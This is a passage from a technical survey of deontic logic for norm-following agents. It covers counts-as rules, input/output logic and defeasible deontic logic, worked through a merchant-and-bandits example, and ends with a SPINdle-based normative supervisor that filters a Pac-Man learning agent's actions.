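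A second operator, Dₛ, stands for "institution s recognises that". It obeys the axioms K and D, like O in standard deontic logic. The principle that A ⇒ₛ B implies Dₛ(A → B) links ⇒ₛ to Dₛ. In the hospital example, if the hospital recognises that a clerk opened file X, then by axiom K it also recognises a violation of privacy.

In 2002, Jonathan Gelati and colleagues criticised this link because it mishandles exceptions. At an auction, raising a hand counts as making a bid, but not if the person is only scratching their head. The connective ⇒ₛ allows this exception, since raise ⇒ₛ bid does not imply (raise ∧ scratch) ⇒ₛ bid. But Dₛ(raise → bid) does imply Dₛ(raise ∧ scratch → bid), because the arrow inside Dₛ is a material conditional. The institution would therefore have to recognise the scratch as a bid.

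Alberto Artosi and colleagues objected to the third axiom in 2004. Suppose that a moped counts as a motor vehicle and a motor vehicle counts as motorway traffic, but mopeds are an exception. Under the axiom, a moped still counts as motorway traffic. They accept only cumulative transitivity, which takes us from "A counts as B" and "A ∧ B counts as C" to "A counts as C". This doesn't make a moped motorway traffic, because a motor vehicle that is a moped doesn't count as motorway traffic.

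Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2005), in *Modal Logic Investigations in the Semantics of Counts-as*, start from the simpler idea that a counts-as statement is a classification that holds only in a context. In the most basic version, x counts as y in context c if every situation in c where x holds is one where y holds. Bicycles might be vehicles in the context of one town's by-laws and not in another's. This definition makes the logic very strong, since it allows chaining and extra conditions and makes everything count as itself.

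It also admits classifications that no rule created. If all the fenced fields in a district happen to be muddy, fenced fields "count as" muddy there. The same three researchers address this in *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules* by separating three readings of "counts as", the weakest being mere classification in a context and the strongest a genuine constitutive rule.

| Property | Jones and Sergot | Artosi and colleagues | Boella and van der Torre, 2006 | Grossi and colleagues, basic classification |
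|---|---|---|---|---|
| x counts as x | no | yes | no | yes |
| Counts-as links form chains | yes | only cumulatively | yes | yes |
| The link survives extra conditions | no, but it does inside Dₛ | no | yes, unless a rule with priority applies | yes |

Sileno, Boer and van Engers object to the whole approach, arguing that most accounts treat "counts as" as classification, whereas a constitutive rule often gives someone the capacity to create, change or end an institutional fact by acting. In their view, conditionals alone can't fully describe this capacity. For example, a couple stay married after the wedding, so a program that works out who is married from what is happening now would get the answer wrong an hour later. In a Markov decision process, the state would have to record the marriage. Classification is enough for the merchant's danger, which depends only on the cell the merchant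 is in.

### Norms as the beliefs and goals of an agent

Boella and van der Torre put both kinds of norm into one formal system in a 2004 conference paper. They describe the normative system as if it were an agent whose goals represent the regulative norms and whose beliefs represent the constitutive ones. Here, x counts as y in context C if the system believes y whenever it believes x and C. The beliefs are public because they stand for what the members of a society collectively accept.

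Constitutive norms in this framework also govern changes to the system itself. For example, a vote in parliament can count as the creation of a new norm.

The 2006 version defines an obligation to do x in terms of goals and desires. When the condition holds, the system wants x. If x doesn't happen, the system wants to treat the failure as a violation, and if it treats the failure that way, it wants to punish the agent. The system also prefers that there be no violations, and no punishment without a violation. The agent dislikes being punished. Anderson's reduction inspired the use of violations and sanctions, but in his definition, liability to a sanction follows necessarily from the failure. In the 2006 version, the system decides whether to recognise a violation and whether to punish it, so an agent can still breach an obligation when the offence goes unnoticed or unpunished.

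### Input/output logic

The 2006 paper uses input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, because it allows a fact to lead to a conclusion of a different kind. A rule is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the rule gives when a holds. x is obligatory if the rule is a regulative norm, and an institutional fact if the rule is a constitutive norm. If G is a set of rules and A a set of facts, out(G, A) is everything the rules give for those facts.

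Four principles determine which further rules we may derive from the ones in G:

- SI, strengthening the input: from (a, x) derive (a ∧ b, x).
- OR: from (a ∧ b, x) and (a ∧ ¬b, x) derive (a, x).
- CT, cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) derive (a, y).
- Id, identity: derive (a, a).

The simplest version, out₁, uses only SI, while out₂ adds OR, out₃ adds CT, and out₄ adds both. (The original logics also combine outputs with "and" and allow logically weaker outputs, but the 2006 paper omits both steps for simplicity.) For example, given the rules (a, x) and (x, z) and the fact a, out₁ gives x. With out₃ we also get z, because SI turns the second rule into (a ∧ x, z), and CT then gives (a, z).

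None of the four versions includes Id. Adding it to a set of obligations would make everything that is the case obligatory, a similar problem to the one O(kill|kill) raised in Hansson's logic. Input/output logic can safely allow factual detachment because an input becomes an output only if a rule makes it one.

SI brings back a different problem, because it is the same strengthening of the antecedent that Hansson had to give up. In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to handle contrary-to-duty cases. We look for the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts, and if there are several, we can use a priority relation to choose among them.

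Boella and van der Torre use the priority relation to handle exceptions to constitutive norms. Suppose a fenced field counts as property, but a fenced field by a river does not, and the second rule has priority. The two rules contradict each other for a fenced field by a river. Each is consistent by itself, and we keep the one with priority, so the field isn't property.

### From facts to duties in two stages

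We can now put the two kinds of norm in sequence. Let F be the brute facts, Const the constitutive norms and Reg the regulative norms. Boella and van der Torre calculate

out(Reg, out(Const, F) ∪ F).

The inner part derives institutional facts from brute facts. The union symbol ∪ combines these with the original brute facts, and the regulative norms then produce obligations from the combined set.

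Suppose the merchant is in a cell with bandits and they attack. Writing ⊤ for a condition that always holds, we have:

- F = {at_bandits, attack}
- Const = {(at_bandits, at_danger)}
- Reg = {(⊤, ¬at_danger), (at_danger ∧ attack, unload)}

The first stage gives at_danger. The second stage takes this together with the brute facts and gives two obligations, ¬at_danger and unload. The merchant has already violated the first obligation but can still comply with the second.

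If we combine the two outputs with "and", we get the pragmatic oddity again, a duty to be out of danger and to unload. The constraints remove this oddity by dropping the ban on danger, which conflicts with the facts, so only the duty to unload remains. A program therefore needs the full output to identify which norms the merchant has broken, and the reduced output to determine what it should do now. The facts must also be limited to what the merchant can no longer change. If we added that it is going to fight and keep its goods, the constraints would remove the duty to unload as well.

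The brute facts have to be added back before the second stage because at_danger ∧ attack combines an institutional fact with a brute one. Sun and van der Torre (2014) compare three ways of connecting the stages. In the one they call simple-minded, only institutional facts reach the regulative norms, so the merchant's attack would be dropped after the first stage and the duty to unload would never arise. To avoid this, we'd need another constitutive norm that gives an attack an institutional counterpart.

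The second method, throughput, passes on the brute facts too, as in the formula above. It has the same effect as adding Id to the constitutive stage. So for a designer, the disagreement over whether x counts as x is about whether regulative norms may refer to brute facts directly. Sun and van der Torre think throughput suits most common examples but is awkward when, for instance, a bicycle is a vehicle in the everyday sense and may not be one in the legal sense. If throughput passes on the everyday fact, the rules need a separate term for legal vehicles.

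Their third method, reusable throughput, also feeds obligations back in as if people had fulfilled them. Suppose A4 paper counts as standard size, and standard-size paper ought to have a text area of 25 by 15 cm. A text area of that size counts as standard, and a page with a standard text area ought to have its references in 10-point type. If all we know is that the paper is A4, plain throughput gives only the duty about the text area, while reusable throughput also gives the duty about the type size.

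CT is risky for obligations because people may not fulfil the first duty. If a customer orders goods, the seller ought to deliver them, and once they are delivered, the customer ought to pay. With CT, an order alone would oblige the customer to pay, even if the goods never came. Sun and van der Torre use a weaker principle, due to Xavier Parent and van der Torre, from which it follows only that the goods ought to be both delivered and paid for. The weaker principle is unnecessary for constitutive norms, because nobody can violate them.

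They also label each obligation with the institutional facts behind it. For example, the merchant's duty to unload is labelled at_danger. Someone who disputes a duty to pay under a contract can then deny the duty or deny that there was a contract. Defeasible deontic logic keeps the two stages apart by marking each rule C or O.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes the same order of steps in recent learning agents. The program receives the labels of a state, applies constitutive norms to check for a violation, and returns the result to the agent, which adjusts its policy. If the labels are wrong, the error carries through both stages.

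### Where to put an exception

A designer can often write an exception as either a constitutive norm or a permission. Boella and van der Torre extend their comparison of the two designs to fields by a river, which anyone may enter. The design without property has a permission to enter these fields, while the design with property has a rule that they don't count as property. Entering them is not a violation in either design.

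Their proof also lists the same output for both designs, including the goal that nobody enter the field. Listing that goal for the second design seems to be a mistake, because there it applies only to property, and the riverside field is not property. The violations still match, which is all their definition of equivalence requires.

The choice has larger effects when several norms use the same concept. Suppose we want to let the merchant pass the bandits when it has an armed escort. We could permit an escorted merchant to be in danger. The cell still counts as dangerous, so if the bandits attack, the merchant must unload. Or we could add a constitutive norm that a cell with bandits doesn't count as dangerous for an escorted merchant. Then neither regulative norm applies, and the merchant may keep its goods and fight.

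### How bans and duties pass down

Suppose a counts as b and b is forbidden. Anyone who does a also does b, so the ban on b extends to a. In symbols, a → b is equivalent to ¬b → ¬a, so O(¬b) leads to O(¬a). This is why the hospital's ban on violating privacy covers opening file X.

An obligation to do b works differently, because doing a may be only one of several ways to comply. If a₁ and a₂ are the only acts that count as b, the duty is O(a₁ ∨ a₂), and the agent may choose between them. A particular act becomes obligatory only when it is the only act that counts as b or the others are unavailable. Permission to do b doesn't extend to every act that counts as b either. Someone may have permission to negotiate without having permission to give away another person's goods in the process.

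The context limits what a ban covers. A ban on speeding forbids driving at 65 km/h only on roads where that counts as speeding. Exceptions also limit what a ban covers. If an auction house forbids its staff to bid, they may not raise a hand to bid, but they may raise one to scratch their heads.

A duty to do something doesn't automatically extend to what follows from it. Sun and van der Torre give the example of someone who wants to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt, but doesn't therefore want the pain. Similarly, a duty to go doesn't imply a duty to be in pain, and all three of their methods give this result. In standard deontic logic, if going to the dentist necessarily involves pain, the duty to go does imply a duty to be in pain, because of the rule behind Ross's paradox.

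Given a ban on b, the two-stage calculation produces O(¬b) but not O(¬a), because input/output rules run only from conditions to conclusions. To find out whether a is allowed, we add a to the facts and check whether the first stage gives b. This is practical for an agent with few actions, since a program can test each one in turn.

The ban is the easy part of the merchant example, because a ban on danger also bans cells with bandits, which count as dangerous. If we later decide that cells beside a cliff are dangerous too, we can extend the ban to them by adding one constitutive norm.

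We can test a duty with the version of the game in which a merchant under attack must negotiate and unloading counts as negotiating. We add the possibility that the bandits might also accept a toll.

| Norm | Constitutive norm | Result for the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| F(at_danger) | at_bandits counts as at_danger | F(at_bandits) |
| O(negotiate \| at_danger ∧ attack) | only unloading counts as negotiating | under attack in a dangerous cell, O(unload) |
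| O(negotiate \| at_danger ∧ attack) | unloading and paying a toll both count as negotiating, and nothing else does | under attack in a dangerous cell, O(unload ∨ pay_toll) |
| O(negotiate \| at_danger ∧ attack) | fighting counts as not negotiating | under attack in a dangerous cell, F(fight) |

The second and third rows depend on the word "only" or its equivalent. Given just the rule that unloading counts as negotiating, a program can't conclude that the merchant must unload, because there may be other ways to negotiate. The last row doesn't need a complete list of ways to fulfil the duty, because it states directly that an act fails to fulfil it. The duty then forbids that act. Neufeld uses this form for a Pac-Man agent with a duty of benevolence, where eating a person counts as not benevolent.

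Gaps in the constitutive norms can therefore make the program miss violations or report false ones. If the designer leaves out the norm that cliffs count as dangerous, the program will find no violation when the merchant stands beside one. If the missing norm is that paying a toll counts as negotiating, and the program treats its list as complete, it will report a merchant that pays as a violator.

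## Defeasible deontic logic: one rule language for both kinds of norm

Input/output logic handles exceptions by finding the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts. Twenty rules form more than a million sets, so a program with a long rulebook can't try them all. Defeasible deontic logic is much quicker because the program compares individual rules that disagree. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds unless a contrary rule defeats it. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues developed the logic mainly for legal reasoning, and several programs described in later sections use it to check what a learning agent may do.

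### Facts, rules and priorities

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define a defeasible theory as a set of facts F, a set of constitutive rules, a set of regulative rules and a superiority relation >. In the notation used so far, this is

D = ⟨F, Const, Reg, >⟩,

which is a normative system plus the facts of the case. If r and s are conflicting rules, r > s means that r prevails.

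Both kinds of norm have the same form, with conditions on the left of an arrow and a conclusion on the right. The letter C or O on the arrow marks the rule as constitutive or regulative. The arrow itself shows how firm the rule is:

- A strict rule, a →C b, has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒C b, gives b unless something defeats it.
- A defeater, a ⇝C b, can block the conclusion ¬b but can't establish b.

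*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) illustrates defeasible rules and defeaters with a purchase. The defeasible rule `order ⇒O pay` obliges anyone who places an order to pay. A shop might also require payment within seven days but exempt premium customers with special orders. Written as a defeater, the exemption removes their duty to pay within seven days without obliging them to pay late.

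Conclusions have to be literals (atomic propositions or their negations), so we can't write O(p ∧ q) or O(p ∨ q). Ross's paradox and the pragmatic oddity therefore can't be expressed as formulas. The merchant can still have both a duty to be out of danger and a duty to unload, but we can't combine them into a single duty within the logic.

A rule's condition can be a literal p, which is met when p is true, or an obligation O(p), which is met when p is obligatory. This lets the designer choose between factual and deontic detachment for each rule. In Chisholm's puzzle, for example, a rule with the literal "Jones goes" as its condition obliges Jones to tell his neighbours only if he actually goes.

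### How to prove an obligation

The notation +∂O p means that we can prove, defeasibly, that p is obligatory. The proof is an argument in three steps:

1. Find a strict or defeasible regulative rule for p whose conditions all hold. Such a rule is applicable.
2. List every regulative rule for ¬p, including defeaters.
3. Rebut each rule on the list, by showing either that one of its conditions fails or that some applicable rule for p is superior to it.

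Formally, +∂O p requires an applicable rule r for p such that, for every rule s for ¬p, either we can discard s or there is an applicable rule t for p with t > s. If s is a defeater, t can't be one, because two opposing defeaters amount to a permission to do p and a permission not to, which are compatible. Constitutive rules work in much the same way, with +∂C p meaning "p holds".

The rebutting rule t doesn't have to be r. Suppose a court order and a patient's consent each oblige a hospital to release a file, while a privacy rule and a research rule each forbid it. The court order prevails over the privacy rule and the consent prevails over the research rule, but neither prevails over both. The hospital still has to release the file, because the two rules for release together defeat the two against it.

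The matching notation −∂O p means that we can prove O(p) cannot be established. Some literals have neither kind of proof. For example, if the only rule for p is O(p) ⇒O p, the reasoning is circular, because we would have to settle whether p is obligatory before we could prove O(p) or rule it out.

We can never prove both O(p) and O(¬p) as long as the given facts contain no conflicting obligations or permissions and the superiority relation has no cycles. Governatori and colleagues show that if both were provable, every applicable rule for p would have a superior one for ¬p, which would have a superior one for p, and so on. With finitely many rules, this chain would eventually repeat a rule, making a cycle in the superiority relation. Standard deontic logic also rules out conflicting duties, by axiom D, but there a conflict among the premises produces a contradiction, while in defeasible deontic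 logic it only prevents us from drawing the disputed conclusions.

### The merchant by hand

Suppose the merchant is in a cell with bandits and they attack. The facts are at_bandits and attack, and the rules are:

- c1: at_bandits ⇒C at_danger
- r1: ⇒O ¬at_danger
- r2: at_danger, attack ⇒O unload

Rule c1 is applicable because at_bandits is a fact, and no constitutive rule opposes it, so we get +∂C at_danger. Rule r1 is always applicable because it has no conditions, and no regulative rule opposes it, so we get +∂O ¬at_danger. The merchant is in danger and ought not to be, so it has violated the ban. The two conclusions are consistent because O(p) doesn't imply p. Both conditions of r2 hold and no rule opposes unloading, so we also get +∂O unload.

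Now let's permit merchants with an armed escort to be in danger. We write the permission as a defeater and add escort to the facts:

- r3: escort ⇝O at_danger

Rule r1 is still applicable, but r3 now opposes it and nothing rebuts r3. We can no longer prove the ban, so the merchant has violated no norm by entering. We didn't need to declare r3 superior to r1, because any applicable opposing rule blocks a conclusion unless another rule defeats it. If we declared r1 > r3 instead, the ban would stand and the permission would have no effect.

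The duty to unload survives this exception, because r2 depends on being in danger and not on having broken the ban. A designer who wants the duty to lapse as well can make the dependence explicit:

- r2′: O(¬at_danger), at_danger, attack ⇒O unload

If r2′ replaces r2, an escorted merchant may keep its goods. The seaside cottage example works the same way, where the exception also cancels the rule about white fences.

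Obligations as conditions also help with a problem left over from input/output logic, whose two-stage calculation gives a ban on danger but not a ban on cells with bandits. Neufeld and colleagues pass such bans down by rewriting the constitutive norm as a regulative rule. For the merchant, it would be

O(¬at_danger) ⇒O ¬at_bandits.

The drawback is that the same norm now appears twice, since we still need c1 to detect violations. Suppose we later decide that a cell with bandits doesn't count as dangerous for an escorted merchant. If we change c1 but forget to change the other rule, the program will still forbid the merchant to enter the cell.

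### Weak and strong permission

An act q is weakly permitted if we can prove −∂O ¬q, which means that an attempt to prove q is forbidden fails. A strong permission requires an explicit norm, and Governatori and colleagues explain why this norm shouldn't be an obligation. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If we write the exception as sign ⇒O u_turn and it overrides the ban, every driver who sees the sign is obliged to make a U-turn.

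We can write the exception as a defeater, like r3, or with a third kind of arrow, as in sign ⇒P u_turn. The two behave almost identically. Both conflict with contrary obligations but not with other permissions.

A strong permission can be proved only if every applicable rule for the ban loses to a superior rule, so blocking the ban is not enough. The escorted merchant is strongly permitted to be in danger if r3 > r1, but only weakly permitted if r3 and r1 are unranked. Other rules can depend on this difference. Suppose merchants who are permitted to be in danger must carry insurance, so that P(at_danger) ⇒O insure. Weak permission doesn't meet this condition, so without a ranking the merchant has no duty to insure. Governatori and colleagues add that one can easily change the definition so that weak permission is enough.

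Strong permission implies weak permission. An obligation also implies weak permission, but not strong permission, which requires an explicit permissive norm. For example, an obligation to pay a bill does not by itself give someone strong permission to pay it.

Legal theorists have disagreed about whether to distinguish weak from strong permission. Alf Ross and Norberto Bobbio thought that legal permissions were exceptions to obligations. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin argued that there is only one prescriptive kind of permission, and that "weak" and "strong" describe how we obtain it within a system of norms. Even if they were right, a program has to record how it obtained a permission, because the rules may change. If lawmakers add a new ban, a weak permission disappears, while an explicit permission blocks the ban unless the ban ranks higher.

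### Repairing a violation

*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) introduced the compensation operator ⊗. In a chain a ⊗ b, a is obligatory, and if someone violates a, b becomes obligatory as the repair. The chain resembles "a or b", except that the order matters. Governatori and Rotolo regard a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception. A law that sets a penalty gives its subjects two acceptable options, of which obeying is the better, but Governatori and Rotolo insist that the original duty remains in force when someone breaks it.

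Their main rule of inference combines a duty with the duty that follows its violation. From the norms

A ⇒ B and A, ¬B ⇒ C

we may infer A ⇒ B ⊗ C. Longer chains work in the same way. The chain a ⊗ ¬a is empty, because failing to do a is itself the repair, so nobody can break it.

The 2012 paper gives an exact condition for moving along a chain. A rule with the conclusion c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ … ⊗ cₙ supports the obligation cⱼ if the rule's conditions hold and, for every earlier cₖ,

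- we can prove +∂O cₖ, and
- cₖ is not among the facts, or ¬cₖ is.

With consistent facts, the second line reduces to "cₖ is not among the facts". A duty therefore counts as broken unless there is a record that someone has fulfilled it. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, who apply the logic to a simulated robot arm, describe a stricter condition in which the facts have to show ¬cₖ. The difference matters for deadlines. Take the 2012 paper's example of an invoice:

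invoice ⇒O pay_within_7_days ⊗ pay_5%_interest ⊗ pay_10%_interest

Under the looser condition, a customer who received the invoice this morning and hasn't paid yet already owes interest. The stricter condition avoids this, provided the program records a failure to pay only after the seventh day.

Suppose the customer in the same example misses the deadline, fails to pay the 5% interest, and eventually pays with 10% interest. If we write the three duties as separate rules, the customer has broken two of them. If we write them as a chain, the customer has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than someone who paid on time. Governatori and colleagues think the chain's result matches the legal view.

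For the merchant, the chain needs attack as a condition:

- k: attack ⇒O ¬at_danger ⊗ unload

Rule k replaces r1 and r2 during an attack, and r1 applies only when there is no attack. If r1 also applied during attacks, the merchant would still be violating it after unloading. We have to count derived facts as facts here, because at_danger is derived using c1. When the bandits attack, k gives a duty not to be in danger. The merchant has broken this duty, so k gives a duty to unload.

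The obligations are the same as before, but the verdicts differ. The last row of the table adds the escort and rule r3.

| Merchant in danger and under attack | Separate rules r1 and r2 | Chain k |
|---|---|---|
| Unloads | has broken the ban | has repaired the breach and complies |
| Fights and keeps its goods | has broken the ban and the duty to unload | has broken the chain without repairing it |
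| Has an escort, fights and keeps its goods | has broken the duty to unload | has broken nothing |

The escorted merchant does better under the chain because r3 blocks the ban, so there is no violated duty to repair. Separate rules give the same result if we replace r2 with r2′. Chains and separate rules do differ in how they treat a merchant that unloads. A merchant that passes three groups of bandits and unloads each time commits three breaches under the separate rules and none under the chain. The chain thus expresses the compensatory reading of the merchant's norms, while separate rules express the sub-ideal reading.

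Which is better depends on whether the secondary duty is a price or a punishment. Interest on a late payment is close to a price. The 2012 paper also applies a chain to Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, under which nobody may engage in credit activities without a licence. The civil penalty is 2,000 penalty units, so the rules are

- ⇒O ¬credit_activity ⊗ pay_2000_units
- licence ⇒P credit_activity

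and the second is superior to the first. An unlicensed lender has to pay, while a lender with a licence has broken nothing and owes nothing. So far the result is right. However, the same section of the Act sets a criminal penalty of 200 units, two years' imprisonment or both, and the encoding leaves it out. If we added imprisonment to the chain, a lender who served the sentence would have complied with the Act, which is hard to accept.

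For a similar reason, Hatschka and colleagues object to treating the white-fence rule as an exception. Governatori and Rotolo can reply that having no fence still ranks above having a white one in the chain. That reply is fair when something uses the ranking, but if a program passes on only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant", the ranking is lost and an agent has no reason to prefer the safe route to the route past the bandits.

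The 2006 system makes this harder to avoid, since its rule of inference lets us combine a duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation into a chain even when the designer wrote them as separate norms. In the 2012 system, designers can write chains where they want repairs and separate rules where they don't. Lang's *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (2020) shows that a substantial fragment of the logic of ⊗ translates into ordinary modal logic, so at least part of what ⊗ expresses doesn't require a new connective.

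Governatori and colleagues also define chains of permissions. In a ⊙ b, a is permitted, and b becomes permitted if the permission for a fails. The trigger can't be a violation, because nobody can violate a permission. Their example is the US Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 instead of actual damages. They write this as actual_damages ⊙ statutory_damages. This encoding seems wrong, because it permits statutory damages only if the permission for actual damages fails, whereas the Act lets the owner choose freely. Two separate permissions would fit better.

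### Speed and provers

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all of a theory's obligations and permissions in time at most proportional to the theory's size. They define size as the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of literals, so the merchant's theory, with two facts and the rules c1, r1 and r2, has a size of 11.

The algorithm processes one literal at a time. Once it has proved or refuted a literal, it deletes that literal from the conditions of other rules, or deletes the rules whose conditions now fail. A rule with no conditions left is applicable. Each deletion makes the theory smaller, so the total work is at most proportional to its original size. The theorem covers obligations, permissions and both kinds of chain. The 2012 logic has no constitutive rules, so the result doesn't strictly apply to the merchant's full theory.

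Neufeld and colleagues use the prover SPINdle, which Lam and Governatori released in 2009. *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (2021) lists it among several implementations of defeasible logics, the first of which was d-Prolog. SPINdle reports whether it has proved or refuted each literal and keeps a log of which rules it applied, discarded or found defeated. A person can read the log to find out why an action was forbidden, which isn't possible with a table of Q-values.

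*An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) presents a newer prover written in answer set programming (ASP). The programmer describes a problem with logical rules, and a general-purpose solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them. The prover is a meta-program, meaning it takes the rules of a defeasible theory as data and applies the proof conditions to them.

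Defeasible deontic logic is popular in large part because such tools exist. According to Hatschka and colleagues, it has defeasibility and efficient provers, which other deontic logics lack.

### Unranked conflicts

Logicians call defeasible deontic logic sceptical, because when two applicable norms conflict and neither is superior, neither conclusion follows. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park with two rules:

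- park, vehicle ⇒O ¬enter
- park, emergency ⇒O enter

If an ambulance arrives and nobody has ranked the rules, its driver has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out, so both are weakly permitted. Weak permission doesn't distinguish this case, where one norm forbids entry and another requires it, from the very different case where nobody has forbidden entry. An agent in the driver's position would have no violations recorded whatever it did. In the normative deadlocks described earlier, by contrast, every option violates something, and the program can at least count the violations.

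The conflict can affect other norms too. Suppose that a driver who is forbidden to enter must leave the gate shut, and that a driver in an emergency must open it:

- O(¬enter) ⇒O ¬open_gate
- emergency ⇒O open_gate

Since we can't prove O(¬enter), we discard the rule about leaving the gate shut, and the driver has a duty to open it. This approach is called ambiguity blocking, because the unresolved conflict over entry doesn't affect later conclusions. The alternative, ambiguity propagation, treats the ban on entry as still arguable. The rule about leaving the gate shut then counts against opening it, and again neither duty follows, whether to open the gate or to leave it shut. Governatori and Rotolo argue in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* that the law sometimes requires one treatment and sometimes the other. Their new variant of the logic models both, but someone still has to decide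 which treatment each norm needs.

### No variables

Neufeld and colleagues use a propositional version of the logic, so a rule can't contain variables. We can't write one rule for "any cell next to a cell with bandits". A 10 by 10 grid has 360 ordered pairs of neighbouring cells, so this norm could take 360 rules. Reasoning takes time linear in the size of the theory, but that is less of an advantage when the theory grows so quickly.

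Neufeld and colleagues encountered this problem with norms about which objects are within range of each other. They found it faster to regenerate the relevant constitutive rules whenever the facts changed than to give SPINdle every possible rule at once. This works because the agent only needs the rules for its current position. It also puts part of the normative system in the code that generates the rules, where an error is harder to spot than in a written norm.

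### Who sets the priorities

The designer has to supply the superiority relation, because the logic offers no way to derive it. The designer can use general legal principles, such as preferring a specific rule to a general one, but has to apply them to each pair of rules that might conflict and enter the result.

A fixed ranking may also be too rigid. Neufeld discusses Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot must obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. The robot was expensive, which strengthens its duty to protect itself, and its owners gave the order to fetch selenium weakly. The two duties are therefore equally strong, and the robot circles the selenium deposit endlessly. In defeasible deontic logic, the duty to obey would prevail because it ranks higher. To reproduce Asimov's case, we'd have to write separate versions of each rule for cheap and expensive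 robots and for weak and firm orders, then rank the versions. If we left the two duties unranked, neither would be in force.

Superiority also isn't cumulative, so a rule that is superior to each of a hundred opposing rules defeats all of them together. A designer sometimes wants this, as with a lexicographic order. Hatschka and colleagues let norms add up by writing them as weak constraints, which an ASP solver may break. Each constraint has a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn. Within a level, three duties of weight 1 can balance a single duty of weight 3. The designer then has to choose weights as well as an order.

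## A theorem prover that supervises a learning agent, 2021–2024

In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues connected the theorem prover SPINdle to an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. They took the game from an earlier experiment in which an agent learned a norm from examples instead of a written rule.

Pac-Man moves through a maze and eats food pellets while two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random. It wins by eating all the food and loses if it runs into a ghost. The maze also has two power pellets. Eating one makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them. The game gives 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for each scared ghost and 500 for winning. It takes away 500 for losing and 1 for every time step. Most of the experiments use a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets, where the highest possible score is 2,170. The highest score without eating ghosts is 1,370,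 so a ban on eating ghosts can lower the agent's score by up to 800 points.

### Learning the norm from examples

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf, Mattei and colleagues introduced the ban in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). Their program used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted, then trained a policy on those rewards. A second policy learned from the game's points. At each step, a contextual bandit algorithm chose which policy to follow. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), changing one setting produced either an agent that ate no ghosts or one that scored more points.

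The method almost always kept the agent from eating ghosts. Over 100 games, the agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,268.5 points, compared with 1,675.9 for an agent under no ban.

However, this system represents the norm only as a learned weight of −0.97059 on eating ghosts, which is as hard to read as any norm written as a penalty. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step but not why that policy prefers a particular move. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, the group's 2018 preprint, also notes that in real use the demonstrations would probably come from people with different ideas of how to comply.

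### One move under supervision

Neufeld and colleagues write the norm down and enforce it with a separate module, the normative supervisor, without changing the agent's trained policy. The supervisor receives the state of the game and the list of possible actions, and passes on only the actions that comply with the norm. The policy then chooses among these.

Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,5), two cells to the north. The supervisor takes the following steps.

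1. It turns the state into facts: `pacman_2,3`, `ghost_2,5` and `scared_ghost`.
2. It generates the constitutive rules that matter at these positions. One of them is `pacman_2,3, ghost_2,5 →C ghost_north`, which means that Pac-Man might meet the ghost by going north.
3. It adds the ban, `⇒O ¬eat_ghost`, and a rule that links the ban to an action: `scared_ghost, ghost_north, O(¬eat_ghost) ⇒O ¬North`.
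4. It runs SPINdle, which proves `+∂O ¬North`.
5. It removes North from the list and passes on South, East, West and Stop, provided no walls are in the way.

The policy then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If SPINdle proves that an action is obligatory, the supervisor passes only that action to the policy.

The ghost's next move is uncertain, so Neufeld and colleagues cautiously count any move that could result in eating a ghost as eating one. Going north is therefore forbidden in the example, even though the ghost might move away.

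### Why the counts-as link becomes a ban

The constitutive rule `North →C eat_ghost` is the natural way to encode that going north counts as eating a ghost in this situation, but it doesn't help the supervisor. The rule applies only if North is a fact, and Pac-Man hasn't moved yet. SPINdle also can't derive a ban on North from the ban on eating ghosts.

The supervisor removes an action only if SPINdle proves a ban on the action itself. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use the regulative form described earlier, in which one ban triggers another. They also use it because SPINdle has one kind of literal for both states and actions, and they keep the two apart by always putting actions inside the scope of O.

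### When every action is forbidden

If scared ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor, every action may lead to eating one, including standing still. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each possible action a, it adds O(a) to the facts, runs SPINdle again and reads the log to see what happened to each rule. The score is

score(a) = number of norms applied − number of norms defeated.

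The supervisor ignores norms whose conditions don't hold. It passes the actions with the highest score to the policy, which chooses among them if there is a tie. The idea comes from Kumārila, a 7th-century Indian philosopher, who resolved conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

If the same n norms apply whatever the agent does, and an action breaks v of them, its score is (n − v) − v, or n − 2v. The action that breaks the fewest norms therefore scores highest, however serious those norms are. Suppose a hospital robot can either push past a patient, which breaks a norm against hurting people, or wait, which breaks one norm about punctuality and another about blocking corridors. Pushing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and waiting scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the supervisor recommends pushing.

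The superiority relation doesn't solve this problem, because it ranks only rules with opposite conclusions, and being on time and not hurting people conflict only in this corridor. The score also depends on how the designer writes the norms, since splitting one norm into two rules doubles its weight.

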